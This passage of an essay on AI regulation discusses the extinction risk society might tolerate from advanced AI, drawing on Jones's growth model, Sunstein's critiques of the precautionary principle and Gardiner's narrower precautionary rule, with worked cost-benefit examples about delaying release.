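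That conclusion depends on whose lives count. Someone alive today gains a great deal if AI halves the risk of dying. But if the population stays constant, longer lives do not increase the total number of years lived, and extinction destroys all the years that later generations would have had. A regulator who gives those generations substantial weight will accept much less risk than one who considers only current voters.

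The model also gives a rough ceiling for the tolerance. With *v* at 6 and growth of 10%, society should not start if the yearly risk exceeds 1.7%. If AI raises growth by only one percentage point, the ceiling falls to 0.17%. The 2022 tournament's figures are below both ceilings, and 7% a year is far above them.

Two assumptions favour going ahead. Jones assumes that society can switch AI off whenever it wants, which people could not do after losing control. The basic model also includes only two options, risky AI or none, whereas a government might get most of the benefits a few years later at much lower risk. Jones considers this possibility in a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). The United States in effect gave up about 4% of a year's output to fight Covid-19, which threatened to kill about 0.3% of the population. Jones argues that anyone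 who thinks AI is at least that dangerous should be willing to invest a comparable amount in reducing the risk. This is also a consistency argument, and it supports spending more.

### Precaution with dangers on both sides

Some people would avoid calculations like these and apply the precautionary principle, which in its strong form requires regulators to prevent any possible serious harm, even if the evidence is speculative and prevention is expensive. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) that this version gives no guidance. Releasing a powerful AI system might lead to loss of control, so the principle forbids it. If the system is withheld, patients it would have helped to cure might die, so the principle forbids that too. Any compromise carries some of each danger, so the principle, applied evenly, rules out every option.

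Sunstein thought that people who invoke it seldom notice this because they consider only some of the risks. They can picture a loss caused by something new more easily than a benefit that never arrived. Huber had described the same habit among legislators.

One reply is that irreversible losses are a special case, and Sunstein partly accepted it. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he argued that when a decision may be irreversible, it is worth paying something to keep the choice open until people know more. Suppose a new system has a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction, and delaying it by a year would forgo $2 trillion of benefits. If each life on Earth is valued at $8.75 million, the expected loss from releasing the system is about $7 trillion. The delay is then worth its cost if a year of testing has at least a 30% chance of revealing the danger when it exists. If testing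 would reveal nothing, society would forgo the $2 trillion and still face the same risk.

Deaths among patients waiting for a cure are irreversible too, so irreversibility alone does not decide whether a tolerance for loss of control can be set. But a government that finds it has delayed a medicine too long can still approve it and help later patients, whereas nobody could correct a strict loss of control.

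The philosopher Stephen Gardiner offered a narrower rule in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), adapting conditions from John Rawls. Decision-makers should choose the option with the least bad worst case only when they have no reliable probabilities, when they care little about gains beyond what that option guarantees, and when the other options have outcomes nobody could accept. Loss of control seems to meet the first and third conditions. Jones's model is relevant to the second, which holds for comfortable people who would get only a higher income from AI, but not for someone with a fatal disease that AI might cure.

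Even a precautionary principle restricted to catastrophes can forbid both releasing advanced AI and withholding it. Advanced AI might help prevent an engineered pandemic or another disaster on the same scale, so withholding it could also risk irreversible loss. A regulator would then need at least rough probabilities to judge which danger is greater. If AI removed an extinction risk of one in 100,000 a year and added one of one in 20,000, precaution would favour withholding it, or releasing it if the figures were reversed.
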